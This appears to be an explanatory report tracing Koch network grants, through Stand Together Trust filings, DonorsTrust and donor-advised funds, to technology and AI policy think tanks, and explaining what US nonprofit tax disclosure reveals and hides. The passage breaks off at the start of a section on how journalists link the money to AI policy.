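# Koch network grants to technology policy groups: where the money goes and what is disclosed

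## Which Koch organisations give the money, and what must each disclose?

Charles Koch, the longtime head of the Kansas conglomerate Koch, Inc., has for decades funded think tanks, university programmes and advocacy campaigns that favour free markets and limited government. He and his close associates control the Koch network, a set of charities, advocacy groups and funds that now mostly use the name Stand Together. The network's grantees, which receive its money but are not part of it, include many of the American groups that argue for light regulation of technology, including AI. Most of what outsiders know about the grants comes from the yearly returns that tax-exempt organisations file with the IRS, the US tax authority. How much an organisation must disclose in its return depends on its legal type, and the Koch network uses several types.

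The Center for Media and Democracy, a progressive watchdog, put the network's net spending at $833 million in 2023, the highest total it had recorded. Gross spending was $1.5 billion, but $715 million of that only moved from one Koch organisation to another. The net total covers election spending and ordinary charity as well as policy work, and it depends on the Center's judgement of which organisations Koch controls. The Center counts 34 organisations, including seven political action committees, and also treats the Mercatus Center and the Institute for Humane Studies, both at George Mason University, as part of the network.

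### The grant-makers and their legal types

Section 501(c) of the US tax code sorts nonprofits into numbered types. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and it must stay out of election campaigns. Every 501(c)(3) is either a public charity, which gets money from a range of supporters, or a private foundation, which usually has one source of money. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation can lobby without the limits that apply to a charity, but gifts to it are not deductible. A 501(c)(6) organisation is a business league, which serves the shared interests of its members.

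Stand Together Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 contains the fullest single list of the network's grant-makers. Its Schedule R, which covers related organisations, lists ten tax-exempt bodies. The table shows the main grant-makers among them, plus the Trust itself and the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce.

| Organisation | Tax number | Legal type | Return | Other names in the records |
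|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand Together Trust | 46-3508366 | Public charity | 990 | The Seminar Network, Inc. (legal name) |
| Stand Together Foundation | 27-3197768 | Public charity | 990 | Stand Together, Inc. |
| Stand Together Fellowships | 27-4967732 | Public charity (school) | 990 | Charles Koch Institute |
| Charles Koch Foundation | 48-0918408 | Private foundation | 990-PF | Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation |
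| Charles Koch Charitable Fund | 85-4058882 | Private foundation | 990-PF | Charles Koch Charitable Foundation; Charles Koch Foundation II |
| Believe in People | 47-3175931 | 501(c)(4) | 990 | TSN Institute |
| Key Change | 83-3116152 | 501(c)(4) | 990 | CCKC4 |
| Stand Together Chamber of Commerce | 45-3732750 | 501(c)(6) | 990 | Freedom Partners; Seminar Network Chamber of Commerce |

The Trust matters most for policy grants. It gave away $132 million in 2024, and the Center for Media and Democracy says it has been the network's primary funder of outside policy groups in recent years. Stand Together Foundation, which spent $62.4 million in 2023 according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Foundation* page, mostly backs less contested causes such as youth mentoring and drug rehabilitation.

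To count as a public charity, the Stand Together Trust must usually show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Gifts from one person or private foundation count only up to 2 percent of total support, while gifts from other publicly supported charities count in full. For 2020 to 2024 the Trust reported total support of $676 million and excluded $273 million as excess over the cap, which left its public support at 57.8 percent. The cap was about $13.5 million per donor, so at least $273 million came from donors who each gave more than that, and whom the Trust does not name. Stand Together Fellowships does not have to meet this test because it is classified as a school.

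Among the private foundations, the Charles Koch Foundation is the older and larger. InfluenceWatch's *Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation*, published by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes it as Koch's main vehicle for charitable giving, with a focus on academic centres and professorships. It spent $67.9 million in 2024 and held $759 million in assets, according to ProPublica's *Charles Koch Foundation* page. The newer Charles Koch Charitable Fund received its first contributions, $115 million, in 2020 and has received none since, according to ProPublica's *Charles Koch Foundation Ii* page.

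The 501(c)(4) organisations hold far larger sums. Koch, Inc. transferred $4.3 billion in stock to Believe in People in 2022, according to the Center for Media and Democracy.

The Trust's Schedule R does not list the Chamber of Commerce, although the Chamber is plainly part of the same operation. The Chamber charged the Trust $1.3 million for administrative services in 2024. Brian Hooks, a director of the Trust, is the Chamber's chairman and chief executive, and Dale Gibbens sits on both boards. Schedule R covers organisations under common legal control, as tax law defines it, and sharing a building or a few directors does not meet that definition. The schedule therefore does not show the whole network, and it omits a body that spent $365 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Chamber Of Commerce Inc* page. Charity Navigator's *Stand Together Chamber of Commerce Inc* entry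 lists the Chamber as a 501(c)(6). That is consistent with the Chamber's return for 2023, which gives its purpose as advancing the common interests of its members (Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, 2024).

Even where Schedule R does apply, it is hard to tell which organisation controls which. In *Charles Koch's Nonprofits 2021 IRS 990 Tax Filings* (2022), KochDocs, an archive of documents on Koch groups, built ownership trees from the "direct controlling entity" entries in the returns and found some of the entries inconsistent. The Stand Together Trust has a "Class A member" that can remove directors, appoint the chair and approve major transactions, but the Trust's 2024 return does not name that member. The most likely candidate is Stand Together Fellowships, which claimed control of the Trust on its own 2021 return.

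### What the public can see: grants

Private foundations file Form 990-PF and must list all their grants on it, with no minimum. All the other organisations in the table file Form 990 and report grants to American organisations on its Schedule I. They must list every recipient of more than $5,000 in the year, with its name, address and tax number, and the amount and purpose of the grant. The rule is the same for a public charity, a 501(c)(4) and a 501(c)(6), so the Chamber's grants are as visible as the Trust's.

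The Trust's 2024 return lists 222 recipients, including the University of Texas at Austin, which received $5,700. The listed grants total $131,967,634, while the Trust's expense statement shows $132,021,756 in grants to domestic organisations. The $54,122 difference is presumably the grants too small to list.

These lists have three limits. The purpose column is often uninformative, and many entries in the Stand Together Trust's list read only "General Operating", meaning money not tied to a named project. Recipients outside the United States are not named, so one $80,000 grant in 2024 appears only as money for Canada or Mexico. The Trust also wrote "see attached" in the schedule itself and put the names in a separate listing at the end of the return, so a search of the form's own fields for a grantee will find nothing.

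### What the public can see: donors

Organisations list their large contributors on Schedule B, and a private foundation must publish that schedule with the names included. Whoever gave the Charles Koch Charitable Fund $115 million in 2020 should therefore be named in the public copy of that year's return.

A public charity names donors to the IRS on Schedule B but may withhold those names from the public. On its 2024 return, the Stand Together Trust also withheld the amounts, on the ground that they would help identify contributors. A charity that passes the one-third support test need only list for the IRS those donors who gave at least $5,000 or 2 percent of the year's contributions, whichever is more. For the Trust in 2024, 2 percent was about $3.1 million.

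Schedule R also covers large transfers between related organisations, so it identifies some of the Trust's donors. Of the $152.8 million in contributions the Trust received in 2024, $113 million came from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund and Stand Together Foundation. The source of the other $39.8 million is not public. The Trust pools its contributions, and no filing shows which donor's money paid for which grant.

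Until 2020, 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) organisations had to give the IRS the names of their larger donors, which the IRS kept confidential. Treasury Decision 9898, a regulation of May 2020, ended that requirement. These organisations must still report the amounts and keep the names on file, and the IRS can ask for them in an examination. The public never had access to the names, but now the IRS no longer routinely receives them for donors to groups such as Believe in People or the Chamber.

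Even a full Schedule B might reveal little about the Chamber's funding, because it covers only contributions. According to ProPublica's figures, the Chamber booked $211 million of its $433 million revenue in 2024 as income from services, and 96 percent of its revenue in 2018. For a membership body, this income most likely includes dues.

### The delay

A return for a calendar year is due on 15 May of the next year, but an organisation can get an automatic six-month extension by asking for one. The Koch organisations tend to use nearly all of it. The treasurer signed Stand Together Fellowships' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2021 on 15 November 2022. The Charles Koch Foundation's *2022 Form 990PF Public Disclosure Copy* (2023) is stamped 11 November 2023, and the Chamber's 2023 return is stamped 10 November 2024. A grant made in January 2021 could therefore go undisclosed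 for 22 months, and one made that December for 11 months.

Filing can take longer. Cause IQ, a commercial database of nonprofits, records when the IRS received Stand Together Foundation's returns. It lists 15 November of the following year for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 returns, but April 2021 for the 2019 return and June 2020 for the 2018 return.

As of July 2026, the newest return on ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* page was for 2024. With the extension, the 2025 return is not due until mid-November 2026. Grants the network made in 2025 may therefore not become public until late 2026, and its 2026 grants may not become public until late 2027.

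### Names change, tax numbers do not

A Stand Together Trust event page describes the Trust as formerly the Charles Koch Institute. That history is inconsistent with the other facts, which are that the Trust's legal name is The Seminar Network, Inc., and that Stand Together Fellowships has its own tax number.

Legally, the Charles Koch Institute became Stand Together Fellowships, and Stand Together Trust has always been a separate organisation. The Institute's 2021 return, under tax number 27-4967732, gives its legal name as Charles Koch Institute and its trading name as Stand Together Fellowships, and lists Stand Together Trust (46-3508366) as a separate related organisation. The separation was already in place in KochDocs' *2018 Charles Koch Institute IRS Form 990*, which lists The Seminar Network among the Institute's related organisations. SourceWatch's *Stand Together Fellowships*, a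 page in the Center for Media and Democracy's online encyclopedia, also says that the Institute began in September 2011 and later took the Fellowships name. The Trust dates from 2013.

Still, the event page had some basis. The Institute made $47.8 million in grants in 2021, many of them to policy groups. The next year its total spending fell from $54.1 million to $4.7 million, according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Fellowship* page, while the Trust's rose from $60.6 million to $124.2 million. Noelle Huffman managed data and operations at the Institute in 2021 and was a director of operations at the Trust in 2022, the first year since at least 2018 in which the Trust reported any salaries. This suggests that the grant programme and some of its staff moved from the Institute to the Trust, while both corporations continued to exist.

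Tracking only one of the two organisations gives a false trend. Their combined spending rose roughly 12 percent, from about $115 million to about $129 million, but the Trust's record alone makes it look as if the network's policy giving doubled in a single year.

The other names are also easy to confuse. In 2018 the Trust was a public charity called The Seminar Network, Inc., and the Chamber was a business league called The Seminar Network Chamber of Commerce, Inc. KochDocs' *2018 Seminar Network Chamber of Commerce IRS Form 990* (2020) shows that this was the Chamber's third name in its first seven years, after Association for American Innovation and Freedom Partners. "Stand Together, Inc." on a return for 2018 means the Foundation, not the Trust or the Chamber, as KochDocs' *2018 Stand Together Foundation Form 990* (2020) shows. The two most confusing names differ only by a middle initial.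 The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation is an old name of the Charles Koch Foundation, but the "Charles Koch Charitable Foundation" on the Institute's 2021 return has the tax number of the Charles Koch Charitable Fund, a separate foundation whose first return covers 2020.

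## What do the tax filings show going to technology policy groups?

The Stand Together Trust's return for 2025 was due in mid-November 2026, but no public copy had appeared by early December, so the latest traceable grants are from 2024. That year, the Trust gave $5.7 million to the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes AI and other new technologies. It gave a total of $4.9 million to twelve other groups that work on technology regulation, five of which also cover many other subjects.

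The amounts in the table come from the grant list at the end of the Stand Together Trust's 2024 return.

| Grantee | What it does | Focus | Grant in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | Promotes emerging technology, especially AI and energy | Technology | $5,720,600 |
| Cato Institute | Libertarian think tank | Many issues | $1,893,492 |
| American Enterprise Institute | Centre-right think tank | Many issues | $1,330,000 |
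| Center for Growth and Opportunity | Research centre in Logan, Utah, on innovation and regulation | Technology | $395,318 |
| TechFreedom | Legal advocacy on internet speech and technology regulation | Technology | $280,000 |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Digital civil liberties | Technology | $220,000 |
| Niskanen Center | Centrist think tank | Many issues | $220,000 |
| R Street Institute | Free-market think tank with a technology programme | Many issues | $215,908 |
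| Phoenix Center | Law and economics of telecommunications | Technology | $120,000 |
| Technology Policy Institute | Economics of the internet and communications | Technology | $80,000 |
| Engine Foundation | Research and advocacy for start-ups | Technology | $75,000 |
| Mercatus Center | Market-oriented research at George Mason University | Many issues | $71,730 |
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) | Think tank on innovation policy | Technology | $10,885 |

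These groups take different positions on regulation. TechFreedom usually warns against new rules, while the Center for Democracy and Technology has long campaigned for stronger privacy law, so a grant from the Trust does not prove that the recipient favours light regulation.

### How large is the technology share?

The eight groups that work mainly on technology received about $6.9 million, or 5.2 percent of the $132 million that the Trust gave to American organisations. Abundance received 83 percent of the $6.9 million. The other seven shared $1.2 million, or 0.9 percent of the $132 million. Because the estimate depends largely on one grant in one year, the 2025 figure could be very different.

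Adding the full grants to the five multi-issue think tanks raises the total to about $10.6 million, or 8.1 percent. That overstates the technology share, because Cato and the American Enterprise Institute also work on taxes, health care, immigration and other issues. But the choice of these five is a judgement, and other recipients also publish on technology. The RAND Corporation, the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment, the Reason Foundation and the American Legislative Exchange Council received a combined $2.5 million. Counting their grants in full would bring the total to $13.1 million, or 9.9 percent.

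By any of these counts, technology is a small part of what the Trust funds, and education is a much larger one. The VELA Education Fund, which backs alternatives to conventional schooling, received $7.9 million, more than all eight technology groups combined. The online teaching charity Khan Academy and two related school organisations received a total of $8.5 million. Abundance's grant was still the fourth largest on the list, behind those to VELA, the free speech group FIRE and Khan Academy.

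### Why these totals are not "AI funding"

Of the 222 entries in the Trust's list, 192 give the purpose only as "General Operating", which leaves the grantee to decide how to spend the money. The Phoenix Center may have used its $120,000 for work on broadband, for example, and Cato may have used its money for work on trade. The return doesn't show how much of the $6.9 million or the $10.6 million paid for work on AI.

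The Trust's award letters forbid grantees to use the money for lobbying or political purposes, and the Trust may ask for a report on how they spent it. The lobbying ban is narrow because tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, which excludes most research papers, opinion articles and comments to regulators. A general grant can also free a group's other income for lobbying, within the limits that apply to charities.

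Another 29 entries, worth $3.5 million, give the purpose as "KAP", which the return does not define. They include the grants to ITIF and the Center for Growth and Opportunity. KAP most likely stands for Koch Associate Program, a training programme for nonprofit employees that the Charles Koch Institute used to run. There is some support for this reading in the return, which states that some grants enabled grantees' employees to attend the Trust's classroom programmes.

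The grant amounts also suggest this. Eleven of the KAP grants are not in whole dollars, and nine of those are within a cent of a whole number of thirteenths of a dollar. Prorating a round annual sum over 26 fortnightly pay periods would produce this pattern.

If this is right, ITIF's $10,885 probably helped pay for an employee's time in a training programme rather than policy research. Other grants under the KAP code are too large for that. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, received $993,354, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity received $395,318. The list has one line for nearly every recipient, so these larger sums may combine a training payment with other support under one code.

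The list may also leave out some technology funding. The Trust gave $3.6 million to two sponsors of donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust and Greater Horizons. It gave another $5.6 million to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, the Edward Charles Foundation and the Tides Center, fiscal sponsors that house projects with no legal status of their own. Together, these five organisations received more than the eight technology groups did. Some of the money may have gone on to technology projects, but the Trust's return does not list the final recipients.

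### Where the Trust's money came from

About 74 percent of the Trust's contributions in 2024 came from the two related organisations named on its Schedule R. The Charles Koch Charitable Fund gave $63 million in cash and Stand Together Foundation gave $50 million.

The $63 million must come from the $115 million that the Fund received in 2020 and the investment returns on it. The Fund's tax filing for 2020 should list the donor.

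The source of the $50 million is much harder to trace. According to the *Stand Together Foundation* page on Grantable, a commercial grants database, other grant-makers' tax returns record $130.8 million in grants to the Foundation between 2020 and 2025. Of that, $106 million came from National Philanthropic Trust between 2020 and 2023. The Trust makes grants on the advice of donors it need not name, so the original source is unknown. It is also impossible to show that this money was part of the $50 million.

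Some of the money that Stand Together Trust granted to Abundance or TechFreedom in 2024 may have come from a gift made years earlier. The Trust took in $278.6 million in contributions in 2021, according to ProPublica, but its *Form 990* for 2022 shows that it made only $57.4 million in grants in 2021. Over the next two years it spent $159 million more than it took in.

The Trust also sent small sums the other way, giving $500,000 each to Stand Together Foundation and Stand Together Fellowships. Both grants are included in the $132 million. Five other recipients, which received $15.4 million in total, list the Trust's street address, 4201 Wilson Boulevard in Arlington. VELA is the largest of the five. A shared address does not prove control, and none of the thirteen technology groups in the table has that address in the Trust's list.

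### The AI investment fund

In 2024 the Trust also paid $4.5 million into Trust Ventures AI Fund LP, a partnership based in Austin, Texas, as an investment rather than a grant. The Trust owns 99.79 percent of the partnership, and its share of the assets was worth $6.3 million at the end of the year, about 2 percent of the Trust's total assets.

The payment buys an asset that may pay a return, unlike a grant, which a think tank keeps and spends. Schedule R uses the same code for gifts, grants and capital contributions, so readers could easily mistake it for a grant. The payment does not appear in the list of 222 grants, so adding it to the technology total would be an error.

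If the fund invests in what its name suggests, the Trust has a direct financial interest in AI. Schedule R lists the fund's activity only as "investments" and does not name any companies. The interest is small so far. The Trust's share of the fund's income in 2024 was $70,862, compared with total revenue of $172.6 million. It would be hard to argue from these numbers that the Trust funds technology policy groups to protect its investment.

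### The university route

The Charles Koch Foundation's 2024 Form 990-PF lists $64.1 million in grants, most of it to universities. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, which received $500,000, is the only one of the eight technology groups on the list. With the Trust's grant, the centre received $895,318 from the network that year. Together, the two grant-makers gave the eight groups $7.4 million of their $196 million in grants, or 3.8 percent.

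That percentage excludes any technology research the Foundation funds at universities. The Foundation's largest grant by far was $23.7 million to the George Mason University Foundation, a separate charity that receives private gifts for the Virginia university. Utah State University received $2.5 million.

The Foundation lists all of these grants as "General operating support", but that label cannot be taken literally. According to the same return, the Foundation asks applicants to name the specific project they want it to support, and it generally does not pay universities' overhead. The grant list also gives general operating support as the purpose of a $49,043 grant to the University of the City of London, while a separate statement on the same grant gives it as "programming support". The public list therefore does not show what each grant is for.

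A grant to a university's fundraising foundation therefore does not show which school, department or centre received the money. At George Mason, the recipient could be the economics department, the law school or a research centre such as Mercatus. Mercatus is a separate charity with its own tax number, so the Trust's $71,730 grant to it is visible. If the George Mason University Foundation passed money on to Mercatus, the foundation's return should list the payment but would not have to link it to Koch.

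If a tenth of the $23.7 million paid for research on technology policy, that would be $2.4 million, more than the Trust gave any technology policy group except Abundance. But nothing in the return shows that a tenth went to such research.

The grant agreements would settle the matter. Transparent GMU, a group of George Mason students, requested them under Virginia's freedom of information law and went to court to get them. In 2018, during the case, the university released some older agreements that it held itself. These had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a say in choosing some professors.

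In *Transparent GMU v. George Mason University* (2019), the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled against the students, holding that the George Mason University Foundation is not a public body under the state's public records law. This meant that a private foundation attached to a public university did not have to release its agreements with donors. The ruling did not decide whether the agreements were proper, and it did not block access to agreements in the university's own files, such as those released in 2018.

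### The Chamber's grants to R Street and TechFreedom

The Stand Together Chamber of Commerce has also given money to two of the groups in the table. Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, a profile in another commercial grants database, lists general support grants of $100,000 to R Street in 2024 and $40,000 to TechFreedom in 2023.

Kindora probably dates the R Street and TechFreedom grants a year too late. It lists a $25 million grant to Americans for Prosperity Action, the network's political action committee, under 2024, but the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce's *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities*, a schedule in its return for 2023, lists that payment under 2023. Three grants that Kindora dates to 2023 also match the recipients and amounts that Cause IQ gives for 2022. The R Street grant therefore most likely belongs to 2023 and the TechFreedom grant to 2022,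 so neither should count toward the table's 2024 totals. Both amounts come from the database, so they are less certain than the Trust's.

Even if the amounts are right, technology groups receive very little of the Chamber's money. Its main grantee is Americans for Prosperity, the network's advocacy group, for which Kindora lists $130 million in 2024 and $121 million in 2025. The Chamber's own schedule shows $237.1 million in dues and similar payments from members in 2023. Kindora's *Stand Together C4 Fund* page records a $200 million grant from that fund to the Chamber. The fund is not among the related organisations listed on the Trust's Schedule R.

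## What can be traced once money passes through a donor-advised fund?

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. About a quarter of individual giving in the United States goes through these accounts, according to Simani's ProPublica investigation *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* (2026).

### From gift to grant

Suppose a donor gives $1 million in shares to a sponsor in 2022. The sponsor owns the shares, and the donor can't take them back. The donor can claim the tax deduction for 2022, although no working charity has received anything yet. The sponsor invests the money and has no legal deadline for giving it away, whereas a private foundation must pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year.

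In 2024 the donor recommends a $200,000 grant to a think tank. The sponsor checks that the think tank is eligible, approves the grant and pays it in its own name. The sponsor's Schedule I lists the $200,000 grant to the think tank, but no public filing links it to the donor. The think tank's confidential donor list would also name the sponsor rather than the donor.

The sponsor has real control over grants. Simani found that sponsors tied to large financial firms can cut off charities with little or no explanation. Some stopped grants to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, after the Justice Department charged it with fraud. But sponsors normally follow the donor's advice, so the person who chose the recipient is usually not named on the grant.

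Individuals' tax returns are confidential, but a foundation or other nonprofit that gives to a sponsor must list the gift among its grants, so its return can show part of the money's path. According to the Center for Media and Democracy, Marble Freedom Trust, a group led by the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo, reported on its 2020 return that it sent $41.1 million to DonorsTrust, a sponsor that serves conservative and libertarian donors.

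That filing shows the money going into DonorsTrust, but not where it went next. In 2024 DonorsTrust gave $6.1 million to Consumers' Research, a group that Leo advises and that campaigns against "woke" investing. Leo's role makes Marble a plausible source of that grant, but the two returns can't prove it.

### What DonorsTrust paid technology policy groups

According to its 2024 tax return, DonorsTrust took in $232.1 million in contributions, made $284.1 million in grants and ended the year with $1.36 billion in net assets. The Center counted $195.3 million of the grants as going to more than 300 groups that it labels right-wing. The other $88.8 million includes $36 million for a hospital in Washington and grants to churches and historic sites.

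The return lists these grants to groups that work wholly or partly on technology policy.

| Grantee | What it does | Total in 2024 | Stated purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | Libertarian think tank and magazine publisher | $4,987,225 | General operations |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Think tank that opposes most regulation | $2,751,250 | General operations |
| American Enterprise Institute | Centre-right think tank | $1,954,280 | Mostly named projects, such as the American Dream Initiative; $42,280 for general operations |
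| Cato Institute | Libertarian think tank | $1,288,125 | General operations; $125,000 for an education programme |
| Libertas Institute | Free-market think tank in Utah | $1,101,600 | General operations |
| Lincoln Network | Technology policy group, now called the Foundation for American Innovation | $250,250 | General operations; $50,000 for the "Schoolahoop project" |
| Mercatus Center | Market-oriented research at George Mason University | $154,500 | General operations; $45,000 for a conference and online economics teaching |
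| American Legislative Exchange Council | Drafts model bills for state legislators | $144,100 | General operations |

The eight groups received $12.6 million, or about 4.5 percent of DonorsTrust's grants to American organisations. None of the stated purposes mentions AI, and 83 percent of the money was for general operations. As with the Stand Together Trust's grants, the amount spent on technology is probably far lower than the total.

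DonorsTrust lists no grants to Abundance, TechFreedom or the other six technology-focused groups that the Stand Together Trust funded in 2024. DonorsTrust was therefore not a direct source of hidden money for them that year, unless the amounts were $5,000 or less. Not all its donors want to leave technology companies alone. DonorsTrust gave $250,000 to the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, which argues that search engines can sway voters and that outsiders should monitor them.

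Some of the money went on to other sponsors. The Center counted $3.6 million in grants to six of them, including the charitable funds linked to Schwab and Fidelity. The return lists another $1 million "for a donor-advised fund" at the Jewish Community Foundation of San Diego. If one of these sponsors later funds a think tank, its return will not show that the money came through DonorsTrust or who first gave it.

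### Does DonorsTrust carry Koch money?

The Center calls DonorsTrust the "preferred donor advised fund" of the Koch political network, but its article on the 2024 return cites no transfer from any Koch organisation. The 2024 grant lists of the Stand Together Trust and the Charles Koch Foundation show no grant to DonorsTrust. Both would have had to list one, so neither was a significant direct donor that year.

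The Knowledge and Progress Fund, a Koch family foundation in Wichita, reported grants to DonorsTrust in the years around 2010. Those grants show that Koch money has passed through DonorsTrust, but they are weak evidence of who funds it today.

DonorsTrust's 2024 return shows some grants to groups in or close to the network. The Bill of Rights Institute received $339,700, the Institute for Humane Studies $106,050 and Americans for Prosperity Foundation $79,200. Together, these three grants made up about 0.2 percent of the money DonorsTrust granted. According to the return, no outside person or organisation can appoint DonorsTrust's directors.

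Two funders giving to the same groups is weak evidence that the same donors are behind both. At least five of the eight groups in the table also received money from the Stand Together Trust in 2024, but a libertarian donor with no connection to Koch might well choose the same groups. The Trust also funds these groups openly, so the network has less reason to fund them in secret.

Individual donors are much harder to rule out. DonorsTrust withholds their names, but its public support calculation gives some idea of how concentrated its funding is. The calculation caps each donor at 2 percent of total support, which was about $46 million for 2020 to 2024. DonorsTrust received $2.2 billion in contributions over that period, of which $1.32 billion was above the cap. If $n$ donors exceeded it, together they gave $1.32 billion plus $n$ times $46 million. That sum can't be more than $2.2 billion,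 so $n$ is at most 19. No more than 19 donors therefore gave at least 62 percent of the contributions.

The calculation does not cap gifts from publicly supported charities, so the Stand Together Trust can't be one of the 19 donors. Private foundations and 501(c)(4) groups can be, but their own returns would list the gifts. People and companies publish no such list, so Charles Koch, a relative or Koch, Inc. could be among the largest donors without any public filing showing it. It is equally possible that none of them gave anything.

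### A chain through National Philanthropic Trust

The public record connects the Koch network more closely to a different sponsor, National Philanthropic Trust (NPT), a large Pennsylvania charity that is independent of the Koch family and serves donors of all kinds. Grantable lists $106 million in grants from NPT to Stand Together Foundation, all but $450,000 of it from 2020 to 2022.

NPT's own returns support most of the $106 million. In *Koch Network Uses National Philanthropic Trust to Conceal Transaction*, an article for the Center, Gibson (2022) used those returns to trace more than $80 million in grants to the Foundation between July 2019 and June 2021. The $106 million covers a different period, so this does not confirm the exact total.

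Gibson also found that NPT gave the Stand Together Trust $1.05 million in 2019, $9.75 million in 2020 and $20.15 million in 2021. NPT's money could therefore reach the Trust directly or through the Foundation, which gave the Trust $50 million in 2024.

One Koch organisation is known to have put money into NPT. CCKC4, a 501(c)(4) group associated with Charles Koch's son Chase and now called Key Change, received $1.2 billion in 2020 and reported only one grant that year, of $12.5 million to NPT. If CCKC4 had made the grant directly to a working charity, its tax return would have named that charity.

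Tax savings don't explain why CCKC4 gave through NPT. Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, told Gibson that such a gift is "tax inefficient" because a 501(c)(4) is already exempt from tax and has no use for a deduction. He added that this would not matter if the original donor had already claimed the largest deduction allowed. CCKC4 may have wanted anonymity, or it may have wanted to set money aside and choose the recipients later. The headline's claim that the network used NPT "to conceal" the transaction is an inference about motive, and a Koch executive did not reply to the Center.

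No filing shows that the $12.5 million went into NPT and came back out to Stand Together. Even if all of it did, it would account for less than a sixth of the $80 million that Gibson traced to the Foundation, so most of that money must have come from other gifts to NPT or from investment returns.

The next steps in the chain are no easier to follow, because each organisation pools its money. The Foundation's $50 million was about a third of the Stand Together Trust's contributions in 2024. The Trust gave Abundance $5.7 million that year, and there are several ways to work out how much of it came from the Foundation:

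- If every grant draws on the year's contributions in proportion, about $1.9 million did.
- If the Trust spends its oldest money first, its reserves from earlier years could have covered the whole grant, and none did.
- If the Trust set aside part of the Foundation's gift for Abundance, all $5.7 million did.

The filings are consistent with all three answers. The same problem arises one step earlier, since the Foundation had donors besides NPT. NPT funded the Foundation, which later funded the Trust, which funds technology groups, but this does not establish that an NPT donor paid for Abundance's work on AI.

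Giving through a sponsor can also help the recipient keep its public charity status, because the 2 percent cap generally does not apply to grants from a publicly supported sponsor such as NPT.

### The argument over anonymity

The leading court case on donor privacy involved a Koch group, Americans for Prosperity Foundation. The Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, a conservative Christian legal group, sued California over its requirement that charities raising money in the state give its attorney general the donor names on their Schedule B. The state was supposed to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the schedules online. The Foundation also had evidence that people associated with it had faced threats and violence.

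In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down California's rule requiring charities to give the state their donors' names. The majority reasoned that such demands may deter people from supporting a group, so they must be narrowly tailored to an important need. California collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to begin fraud investigations. The majority relied in part on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), which had protected the civil rights group's membership lists from a hostile state government. The dissenters argued that most donors face no such danger, and that the challengers should have had to show a real burden on donors before the Court struck down the whole rule.

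Groups outside the conservative movement also supported the challengers. The American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund urged the Court to rule against California because they were concerned that a government could use donor lists against any unpopular cause, whatever its politics.

The ruling concerned confidential reports to a state official rather than public disclosure. Federal law already let public charities withhold donors' names from the public, so DonorsTrust's donors would be publicly anonymous even if California had won.

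The case for disclosure is that policy groups try to change rules that affect everyone. They testify to legislators and draft bills, and their advice is easier to judge when people know who paid for it and whether the funder stands to gain. Taxpayers also subsidize charitable giving. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) estimate that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar that an ultra-wealthy American gives to charity. They object that the biggest donors prefer to fund intermediaries and answer to "almost no one".

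Defenders of privacy reply that research should be judged on its evidence, and that critics often use a donor's name to avoid engaging with the argument. This is a fair objection to dismissing a paper because of who funded it, but a less persuasive reason to keep the funder secret, because readers can check the evidence and still want to know about a conflict of interest.

The risk of harassment is the stronger argument, particularly for ordinary supporters. It applies less easily to someone who gives tens of millions of dollars to shape public policy, although wealthy donors receive threats too. A rule that covered only very large gifts to policy groups would protect most donors and still reveal the most important funders. But such a rule might not survive in court, because publishing names is a heavier burden than the confidential reporting the Court rejected.

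DonorsTrust also funds groups that argue for donor privacy. In 2024 it gave $1.56 million to People United for Privacy Foundation and $739,600 to the Institute for Free Speech. This funding is a reason to check those groups' claims carefully, but it does not make the claims wrong.

Grantees can also name their funders voluntarily. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, states in its report *Gilded Giving 2026* that it receives money from the Wallace Global Fund. But a grantee may not know who the donor is when the money comes from a donor-advised fund.

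### Proposed rules

The main reform proposals deal mostly with how quickly the money reaches charities and how the tax rules treat it. They would not require sponsors to publish the name of the donor behind each grant.

A 2017 IRS notice proposed the rule that came closest to addressing the disclosure problem. When calculating its public support, a charity would have had to treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from the original donor. If the sponsor did not identify the donor, the charity would have had to count all its anonymous gifts as coming from one person. The rule would have reduced the advantage of receiving money through a sponsor, but donors' names would still not have been public.

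In 2021 Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which would have tied the immediate tax deduction to paying out the money within 15 years, but Congress did not pass it. In November 2023 the Treasury and the IRS proposed regulations that would define donor-advised funds more precisely and clarify which payments from them are taxable. The proposal left out the 2017 idea about public support. The agencies held a hearing in May 2024 but had not issued final regulations by mid-2025. In September 2026 Collins and colleagues were still calling for structural reform.

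## How have journalists linked Koch money to AI policy, and how well do the links hold?

Reporters who trace a think tank's funding usually start with the funder's published grants. They use tax ID numbers to confirm who received the money, look at what the recipient says about its own donors, and then connect the recipient's staff and positions to a government decision. Tax returns can prove that a payment was made, but reporters need other evidence to show that it affected the decision, and this is usually the weakest part of the case.

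### Following one grant

The Stand Together Trust reported paying the Abundance Institute $5.7 million in 2024, but the grant list does not show that the money paid for work on AI.

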